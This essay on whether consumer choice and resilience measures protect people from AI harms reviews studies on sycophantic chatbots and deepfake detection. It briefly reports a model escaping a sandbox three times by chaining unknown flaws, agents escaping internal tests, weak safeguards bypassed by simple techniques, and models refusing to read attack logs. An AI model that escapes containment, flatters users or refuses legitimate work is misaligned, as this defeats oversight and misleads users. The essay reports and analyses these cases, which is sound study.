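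Customers have much less influence over faults they can't see, and parents don't normally read their teenagers' conversations with chatbots. Reports of inappropriate exchanges with minors prompted the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer regulator, to begin investigating Meta and six other companies in September 2025 over the safety of children who treat chatbots as companions (Fortune, 2026). The pressure led Meta to introduce parental controls and, in January 2026, to pause teenagers' access to its AI characters. The regulator and the press seem to have influenced Meta more than parents switching to other products did.

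Zuckerberg's essay also makes the bolder claim that once billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have "solved alignment to individuals' interests". This treats popularity as proof that a product serves its users. Billions of people use Facebook and Instagram, yet in August Meta agreed to pay billions of dollars to settle claims that it had designed them to be addictive to children, according to AFP's *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*. The settlement doesn't prove those claims, but it shows that people can seriously dispute whether a very popular product serves its users.

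### When somebody else pays

Misuse mostly harms people who never chose the product, so buyers have little reason to take that harm into account. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality.

For example, Revolut, a British digital bank, has moved about 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to Z.ai's GLM models, which it runs on its own servers. Digitalic's *Revolut molla Claude per un'AI cinese installata in casa* reports that some engineers had been spending $1,000 to $10,000 a month on AI with little visible return. The bank says the cost of running AI for coding fell by about 90% in less than a year, though according to one analysis this figure leaves out cloud, staff and monitoring costs. An executive also praised the models' data privacy and the ease of auditing them, according to TechRadar's *We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI*.

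These are sensible reasons, and privacy is a form of trust. But Revolut now uses GLM-5.3, whose safeguards usually failed against simple techniques when Anthropic tested them. That weakness does Revolut almost no harm, because its engineers aren't trying to break into anyone's network. It harms whoever a criminal attacks with another copy of the same model.

Other large companies seem to be choosing mainly on price. In a November 2026 survey of 500 senior executives by the consulting firm Capgemini, nearly six in ten planned to use more open-weight models over the next year, according to Marchandon, in *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*. Capgemini estimated that open-weight models were 87% cheaper than closed ones on average. Half the executives would keep closed models for work complex enough to justify the cost. In a 2025 survey by the same firm, many executives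 had preferred commercial products for their support and security, according to Computer Weekly's *Execs shy away from open models and open source AI*. The two surveys used different questions, so comparing them doesn't give a precise measure of change, but concern about security evidently didn't stop many companies from looking for cheaper models.

Malicious users are customers too, and they want a model that doesn't refuse, so sellers on underground markets advertise "unrestricted" hacking AI. Zuckerberg defines alignment as helping people pursue their own goals, within "important legal and safety boundaries". Those boundaries protect others when helping the user would mean helping a criminal, but user demand favors helpfulness and works against the boundaries.

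Honest users often want weaker safeguards, as malicious users do. A biologist whose questions keep triggering a filter, for example, wants a looser one. Competition alone will therefore tend to weaken safeguards against misuse, although a company that fears a scandal has some reason to keep them. Even well-meaning users can harm others. 404 Media points out that supposedly benevolent AI agents have already flooded people and the internet with spam, although their owners presumably thought the agents were useful.

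### What buyers can't see

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained what can happen when sellers know more than buyers about a product's quality. Suppose half of all used cars are good, worth $8,000 to their owners and $10,000 to buyers. The rest are "lemons", worth $2,000 to their owners and $3,000 to buyers. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer at most the average, $6,500. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons remain on the market. Buyers work this out and offer no more than $3,000. The good cars go unsold even though buyers value them more than their owners do.

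An AI developer that spends heavily on safety is in a similar position to someone selling a good used car. Customers won't pay extra for its model if they can't tell it from a careless competitor's. Warnings from competitors don't help much, because competitors have something to sell. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, an Anthropic executive said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", but a buyer can't know how far to believe this. Digitalic notes that even users who download a model's weights can't verify how the developer trained it.

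The comparison with used cars is too gloomy in one respect. Someone selling an old car may never meet the buyer again, whereas an AI company sells the same model to millions of people and wants them to come back. Akerlof himself saw brand names and guarantees as remedies. But a company's reputation suffers only from failures that somebody notices and traces to its product. Suppose one agent leaks private data once in 10,000 tasks and another once in 100,000. A user who gave each agent ten tasks a day for a month would have a 97% chance of seeing no leak from the first and a 99.7% chance of seeing none from the second. The user could hardly tell from experience that the first is ten times as likely to leak data.

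Independent ratings could give consumers safety information that they can't get from experience. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic the highest grade of seven companies, a C+, and gave Z.ai an F. Nine months later Revolut began running Z.ai's models in place of Anthropic's. The bank's choice was partly defensible, because the index grades a company's conduct, much of which matters little to someone who runs the weights privately. One bank's choice also doesn't show how buyers behave in general, but there is little public evidence that customers change suppliers because of such grades. Ratings may have more effect if insurers or regulators use them.

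### Do people want honest AI?

Flattery is a test of whether customers choose what is good for them. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users or praises them more than they deserve.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers then had 800 participants discuss a real quarrel from their lives with either a sycophantic model or one that disagreed with them. Those who got the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The researchers conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem of sycophancy.

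Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says users know that models flatter people (Stanford University, 2026). But participants couldn't recognise the flattery when it happened. They thought the flattering answers were as neutral as the objective ones, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026).

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with about a third if they had chosen at random, and they tended to say it understood them best. People who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In a separate three-week trial, people assigned to a flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied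 with their real social lives than those assigned to a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

There is good evidence on the other side. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 participants make decisions about things like investing and sharing money. Participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for that choice than against it, yet on average it moved people away from that choice. It also made them more accurate on questions with a right answer. This is probably because even a flattering adviser mentions things people had overlooked. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the opposite. Participants found a more flattering version of the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable.

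So the demand for flattery has a limit, and current models may already be close to it. The studies' results differ partly because people have less pride at stake in an investment than in a quarrel with a friend. Cheng's team also compared flattery only with disapproval, which few people enjoy, but Ibrahim's team offered a neutral option and most participants still preferred flattery. Competition probably won't keep making chatbots more sycophantic, but in personal matters it rewards more flattery than is good for people. Customers' trust in a product is therefore rather weak evidence that it is trustworthy.

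### Telling real from fake

The other kind of discernment is recognising deception. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested 172 people aged 18 to 30 on 40 faces and 40 voices, half of them made with AI. Participants classified 65.5% of the faces correctly but only 54.0% of the voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and they mistook nearly half of the cloned voices for real people. Their accuracy with faces barely predicted their accuracy with voices.

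These listeners were young, had good hearing, wore headphones and knew that some of the voices were fake. A grandparent on a bad telephone line would probably do worse. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 listeners recognised 73% of fake speech clips. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but voice cloning has improved since then.

How accurately people recognise fake faces varies with the software that made them. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) identified nine studies that measured this for realistic fake faces, and in many of them untrained people did little better than chance. For video, *Is this real?* gives accuracy of 58% to 89%, depending on the study. Sound can make a fake video more convincing. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues,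 2024) found in five experiments with 2,215 people that fake political speeches were harder to recognise with an AI-made voice than with an actor's.

People do no better with writing. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people to judge whether a person or a model had written short self-descriptions like those on dating and job sites. Participants were right 50 to 52% of the time. They relied on plausible but mistaken clues, such as first-person pronouns and mentions of family, which they took as signs of a human author.

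Live video is the most encouraging exception. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), 80.5% of people who had talked to an AI-generated person on video said they had realised this within ten seconds. The figure may be too high, because researchers asked afterwards how long it had taken them to realise, and the question itself revealed that the person was AI-generated. AI-generated live video is also newer than fake photographs, so this advantage may not last.

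People often don't know how bad they are at spotting AI fakes. Ivory's participants were somewhat more confident when they were right about a face, but their confidence about voices was unrelated to whether they were right. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) suggests that people misjudge their ability because they remember the fakes they caught and never find out about the ones that fooled them.

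### Training, warnings and labels

Training people to spot AI-generated faces and speech helps a little. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025), Gray, Davis and colleagues spent about five minutes teaching people to look for flaws such as odd hair or the wrong number of teeth. People with ordinary face-recognition skills identified 51% of fake faces after training, compared with 31% without it, but 51% is about what guessing would achieve, and the faces came from an older kind of generator. Mai and colleagues found that letting people hear examples of fake speech improved their results only slightly.

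Ivory and colleagues cite a study in which training made people more suspicious but no more accurate. That is a problem because most of what people see and hear is still genuine. If 10 of every 1,000 phone calls used a cloned voice, a listener who did as well as Ivory's participants would suspect about 5 of the 10 clones, but also about 430 of the 990 real callers. Most people on the phone aren't expecting a test, so they suspect fewer real callers but also miss more clones.

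Warnings have the same side effect. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow report two experiments in which warning people about deepfakes didn't help them recognise fake political videos but did make them disbelieve real ones. This helps dishonest politicians dismiss genuine recordings as AI-made.

Labels are more precise than warnings because they apply to particular items. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain and found that the label lowered belief in both true and false headlines. By contrast, in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2026) found that labelling arguments about public policy as AI-made did not make them less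 persuasive. Cheng's team similarly found that 801 participants trusted advice less if they thought it came from an AI but were just as influenced by it.

These findings are fairly consistent, since readers have to take a headline on trust but can judge an argument on its merits, so knowing who wrote the argument matters less. A label should therefore be most useful when the lie is about identity. For example, a parent who learns from a label that a voice is synthetic knows that it isn't their daughter calling, but a fraudster has no reason to attach that label.

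### Can discernment get help?

Supporters of consumer choice can reply that nobody has to rely on their senses alone. We don't taste food for bacteria, yet we buy it safely because of labels, inspectors and courts. This is a good reply, although each kind of help works only under certain conditions.

Provenance marks record where a file came from. A camera can sign a photograph with a secret digital key, and anyone can then check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the picture since. Some AI companies also hide a faint pattern, or watermark, in what their models produce. A fraudster can avoid a watermark by using an open-weight model, and can often remove a signature by taking a screenshot. A valid mark is therefore strong evidence of a file's origin, but a missing one is very weak evidence until nearly everyone uses them. Suppose half the pictures in circulation are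 genuine. If only 10% of the genuine ones are signed, an unsigned picture still has a 47% chance of being genuine. If 95% are signed, that chance falls to about 5%. Provenance marks are also one of the few measures that reduce false doubt, because honest people can use them to prove their material is real.

People can also pool their judgment. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examines a Reddit forum whose members work out together whether pictures and videos are real. A group can catch clues that one person would miss. This could help with a suspicious video of a politician, but it would be too slow to help someone whose caller wants money within ten minutes.

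A personal AI could work that fast. It could compare a message with earlier ones from the same person, notice a strange bank account and tell the user to wait. Zuckerberg's hopes for the market are most realistic here, since the customer who pays for the protection also receives it and will notice at least some of the failures. But users would first have to choose a trustworthy AI, and they would find it as hard to judge as any other model. The AI must also resist messages written to fool it, without raising so many false alarms that its owner turns it off.

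Audits and liability could improve people's choice of products. An auditor can run the thousands of tests that a customer can't, which deals with Akerlof's problem if the auditor is independent and publishes the results. In September, Zuckerberg called for more outside evaluators. But an audit alone won't make buyers care about strangers. If victims can sue the developer, harm to outsiders costs the company money, which gives it a reason to prevent that harm whatever its customers want.

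Liability works best for harm that is moderate in size and easy to trace. The victims of October's hackers often couldn't tell which model the attackers had used, and it's hard to hold a developer responsible for an open-weight model that strangers have altered. A company worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent a $5 trillion epidemic than a $50 billion accident. Courts are also slow. Meta settled the claims about addiction long after children had begun using its apps.

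### Where discernment protects people

The table brings the two kinds of discernment together. Its entries are judgments based on the evidence above.

| Harm | Choosing products carefully | Recognising deception |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that makes obvious mistakes or refuses ordinary requests | Strong protection, because the buyer sees the fault and can leave | Not relevant |
| A hidden fault, such as flattery or rare data leaks | Weak, unless auditors find the fault and buyers act on it | Little help |
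| A scam aimed at the user | Some help, if the product screens messages well | Some help with crude fakes, little with cloned voices |
| A sexual deepfake | None for the victim, since someone else chose the tool | None for the victim, because it can hurt even when everyone knows it is fake |
| A break-in at a company that holds the user's data | Slight, because customers may leave a careless company afterwards | Slight, if an employee recognises a fake message |
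| An engineered epidemic | None | None |
| Agents that escape from a developer's internal test | Very little, because customers can't see the test | None |

Even when most people can spot a scam, many can still fall for it, because a fraudster needs to fool only a small share of the people contacted. If 99% of people recognise a fake message and the fraudster sends it to a million, 10,000 will still believe it. Better education might raise the share who recognise it to 99.5%, which would halve the number of victims. But if AI makes messages cheap enough for the fraudster to reach twice as many people, there will be 10,000 victims again.

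## What protects people whoever holds the models?

Some defences work whichever AI model an attacker uses. A patched program is as secure against an attacker with an open-weight model as against one with a hosted model. A bank can hold a suspicious transfer without knowing whether AI wrote the message that prompted it, and a company that sells custom DNA can refuse a dangerous order. Such measures already prevent a good deal of hacking and fraud, but they are far from ready for an engineered epidemic, and many are short of money and staff.

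### Safety outside the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for putting most defences where the attack arrives, such as filters that scan incoming mail and lists of known malicious sites. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful page or file, is usually an ordinary message about a deadline with a link in it. The harmful part is the linked page, which the model is not given, so a model would have to refuse to write any emails at all to avoid writing phishing emails.

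Narayanan and Kapoor allowed a few exceptions, such as refusing to make sexual images of children, because those images are harmful however they are used. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, agreed with parts of the argument but objected to blanket statements about where safeguards belong. Experience since then supports both sides. The hosted models that refused to read Hugging Face's attack logs lacked the context that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But leaving texts about pathogens out of a model's training reduces what anyone can learn from it, in any context.

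*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts protections outside the models by when they act. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or riskier to attempt, defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds. If terrorists wanted to shut down a power grid, avoidance could mean international agreements to prosecute them. Defence would include repairing the grid's software, and remedy would include backup power for hospitals and a rehearsed plan for restarting the grid.

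Several mediocre measures can together provide good protection. Suppose that avoidance deters half of all attempts, defence stops 80% of the rest, and remedy prevents 70% of the damage from those that succeed. Then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3%, of the original harm would remain. This assumes that the measures fail independently, which they won't if, for example, a blackout also cuts off the phones that repair crews rely on.

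Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave a similar programme a political aim. He first set it out in a late 2023 essay, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to Marc Andreessen's manifesto for technology. His follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), expands the abbreviation as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants to speed up technology, but chiefly the kinds that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. Buterin thinks protection and decentralisation depend on each other, because where attack is easy, people either live with a constant risk of catastrophe or come under a protector who stays in charge for good. He therefore criticises supporters of decentralised AI who pay too little attention to defence. The criticism also applies to Zuckerberg's later plan, since giving everyone the same capability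 doesn't help much if that capability favours attackers.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since made resilience part of a broader view of AI as a "normal technology", one that may change society as deeply as electricity did, but only as fast as people and organisations can absorb it. Some of that slowness is sensible. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in development but missed two-thirds of cases once hospitals used it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect very capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the "most neglected component" of society's defences and want it to become central.

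If organisations are slow to adopt AI, as this view holds, they will also be slow to adopt it for defence. But an attacker can do harm without going through the same slow adoption process, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

### Help for the people who repair software

The volunteers and small teams who maintain open-source software now have far more reports of flaws to deal with. OpenSSL, whose encryption software much of the internet uses, says it received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70 (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*). Of a little over 400 reports in a year, 43 led to a published flaw. Engineers still had to read and answer the rest, and showing that a flaw is harmless can be harder than confirming that it is dangerous.

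The makers of curl, a data-transfer tool used in a huge number of devices, stopped paying for bug reports because too many were careless or invented, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. Google suspended a similar reward scheme in October. *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, adds that curl's maintainers accepted no security reports in July 2026 because they needed a rest.

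The reports have become much more accurate. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months, but its reviewers had been able to check only about 6,000. In October it began offering free scans whose results go straight to maintainers, without human review. Security testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). They judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but already known or duplicated, and one wrong. But Anthropic intends the service for teams that already keep up with serious reports, so it does little for the most overloaded projects.

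OpenAI paid for more of the repair work. Its *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme, begun in June with the security company Trail of Bits, in which engineers check each finding, remove duplicates, and write and test a fix, which the maintainers can accept or reject. The first projects included curl and the programming language Python. According to a running tally in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, the engineers had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases by early November. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 472 of them (23%), and 207 more fixes were waiting for approval. The other 1,376 issues had no patch yet, so even paid specialists with a frontier model were finding flaws faster than they could write fixes.

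GitHub and Microsoft tried sending maintainers far fewer reports. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot with six open-source projects. AI flagged 9,791 possible problems, Centrum.cz reports, but after automatic sorting and specialist checks the maintainers received only 99, each with a proposed fix. By 15 November they had dealt with 55 of them, or 56%. That isn't strictly comparable with Patch the Planet's 23%, because the projects and the time allowed differed. But it fits maintainers' requests for a few reliable reports with fixes attached.

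*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted only 217 repaired flaws after seven months of Project Glasswing. His count must miss many repairs, since Mozilla alone had fixed more than 217 flaws in Firefox. Still, a large gap between thousands of reports and hundreds of confirmed repairs is consistent with the other figures.

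A timely repair can stop attackers who are already prepared. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 was used to find a flaw in Firefox, which Mozilla fixed two days before a hacking contest in Berlin. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox withdrew, and nobody broke into it.

A fix in the original code still has to reach everyone who uses that code. In *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, Kumari reports an estimate by IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat for a hypothetical flaw in one common component. The flaw might affect 285,000 business applications and take 5.7 million hours of work to remove, at a cost of $712.5 million. That is only 20 hours and $2,500 per application, but someone at each company has to find the component, test the update and install it. Both firms sell services for this kind of work, so the estimate may be high.

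### Software with fewer flaws

Mathematical proof can rule out an entire class of flaws before anyone has to search for them. For instance, a programmer might prove that a program never reads past the end of its own memory, a mistake behind many break-ins. Anthropic's October work on open-source libraries suggests that AI has made such proofs practical for widely shared code. Proving all software correct would take far longer, so it makes sense to start with small components that protect a lot of other software.

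Stronger sandboxes are a good candidate for protecting people whoever holds the models. A sandbox is an isolated space where a suspect program can run without touching the rest of the computer, so that one flaw doesn't expose everything. When Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from one, the model got out three times. The third time, it found three previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. Stronger sandboxes would help even if the programs inside them remained full of mistakes.

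### DNA orders, clean air and vaccines

An attacker needs DNA to build a virus from a computer file, and most laboratories order theirs from a supplier. The supplier can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Screening takes staff time and delays some legitimate orders, but it works equally well whether the customer learned virology from a chatbot or at university.

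The main weakness is coverage. If 95% of suppliers screen their orders, an attacker only needs to find one of the other 5%, or to split a dangerous sequence among several companies so that none of them recognises it. American rules have relied heavily on conditions attached to research funding. A 2024 framework told laboratories with federal money to buy from suppliers that screen, and an executive order in May 2025 called for a revised version. The government has recently tightened its rules on orders. But funding conditions don't bind a group that uses its own money, so screening needs a law that covers every supplier. Even then, an attacker could order from a country without such a law.

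Kapoor and Narayanan would also track access to dangerous materials and have trusted experts try to make harmful compounds with AI's help to find gaps in the controls. These steps would be useful against attackers who don't use AI, too, which makes them easier to justify while the evidence on how much AI helps attackers is unsettled.

If an attacker gets past all of this, the remaining defences have to slow the disease. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months. People detect the virus early, filtered air in buildings reduces its spread, and pocket air testers tell them when to wear a mask. The arithmetic is sound. If 100 people are infected and every case leads to three more, the tenth round of infection would bring about 5.9 million new cases. If cleaner air halved the spread, that round would bring about 5,800, and if masks and staying at home then cut the spread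 by another 40%, it would bring about 35.

Clean air works even against a virus that nobody has identified yet. But fitting and running filters in a very large number of buildings is expensive, and Buterin reported growing recognition of the idea, not wide use. A vaccine can be developed only once the virus is known. In January 2020, Moderna settled on a design for its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but no country authorised a fully tested vaccine until December. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that clinical trials are the bottleneck for new medicines, but want researchers to study how to make trials faster instead of treating their length as fixed.

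### Checking the payment

Fraud is the easiest of these problems to tackle without changing the model, because banks can delay a suspicious payment while they check with the customer, and companies can require two people to approve large transfers. If Arup's employee in Hong Kong had needed a colleague to call the finance chief back, the firm might not have lost any money to the deepfake video call.

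Checks cost money and annoy honest customers, so banks have to choose which payments to examine. Suppose 100 payments in a million are fraudulent, and a bank phones customers about the 10,000 that look riskiest, catching 60 of the frauds. At $5 a call, each fraud caught costs about $830. That is worth paying if the typical loss is $10,000 but not if it is $50, so small frauds will mostly get through.

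Banks check payments more carefully when they bear the loss. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to £85,000 a claim, with the cost split between the sender's and recipient's firms. Both firms therefore have a reason to pay for checks, and nobody has to establish whether AI was involved.

### Who pays for it?

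No comparable rule makes anyone pay for most other kinds of resilience. When one company pays to repair an open-source library, its competitors benefit as much as it does, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes this complaint about PHP, whose October emergency showed how many websites depend on a few volunteers. Quintin wants companies to contribute both money and people (*The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, 2026).

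Companies have begun to contribute modestly. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, announced $12.5 million in grants from donors including Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Clearing up a single hypothetical flaw would cost 57 times as much, by IBM and Red Hat's estimate. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion under the heading of resilience, according to ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, though that sum also covers medical research. ITPro asked more than 50 experts what "AI resilience" meant and got no agreed answer, so it is hard to tell from the size of the pledge how much software anyone will repair.

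Governments could fill the gap, and some of their advisers want them to. A RAND paper (2026) argues that resilience should be the central goal of AI policy. But in its May 2025 budget request, the White House proposed cutting $491 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend organisations that cannot defend themselves.

Kapoor and Narayanan think the reason is partly institutional. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the federal government is not very good at, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with an order. They add that restrictions are "morally satisfying" because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk. In their 2024 essay, they conceded that outside defences impose a great cost on the rest of society. A school that pays for better security because of a company's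 AI model, for example, is in effect subsidising that company.

Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to do catastrophic harm. This would give every owner a strong reason to improve security, but it would also punish some victims, and a small water company couldn't pay for a catastrophe. Buterin has also worked on ways to direct donations to obscure but important software, including one called deep funding. Jurors answer narrow questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and AI models extend their judgments to thousands of other questions. This could help divide a fund fairly once somebody has put money into it.

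### Does resilience need restriction to buy it time?

Almost everyone in the debate over access, including Zuckerberg and Anthropic, supports these measures. They disagree about whether society can prepare fast enough if nobody restricts access to the models.

Kapoor and Narayanan worry most about what enforcing restrictions for long would require. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading took decades of diplomacy and inspections, and was feasible because enriched uranium is so hard to make. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, so they expect governments to demand ever more control over what people may publish. As an example, they cite the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, during which it put a programmer under criminal investigation. The government eventually gave way, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting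 access to advanced models may help in the short run, but fear that a country relying on those limits would be badly exposed when a cheaper way of training models arrived.

Bernardi and colleagues are more willing to combine the two. They recommend staged releases to give society more time to adapt. They also warn that adaptation can be very slow even when the danger is plain, as when countries took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

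Buterin dislikes central control, but in an emergency he would go further than either. If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies renewed their approval every week. Buterin calls such measures "temporary stopgaps", because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. But he thinks a year of urgent preparation could be worth far more than many complacent years.

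How much a delay helps depends on how fast defenders fix flaws. Kumari cites a study in which half of the flaws in third-party software components were still there after 358 days. If companies removed flaws at that steady rate, they would clear only 21% during a four-month restriction, which is about as long as restrictions on hacking ability now last. If they took 30 days to remove half, they would clear 94% in the same period. Money for repairs therefore makes a restriction more useful, and a restriction gives defenders a chance to make repairs before attackers get access, so the two camps have less reason to disagree about hacking than they think.

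There is more room for disagreement about biology. Four months is too short to fit filters in a country's schools or to test a vaccine against a virus that doesn't exist yet. Someone who thinks AI adds little to the danger will conclude that the delay isn't worth the burden on honest researchers. But if AI adds a lot, governments and developers would have to restrict the most dangerous biological help for years, including help from open-weight models, until the physical defences were ready.
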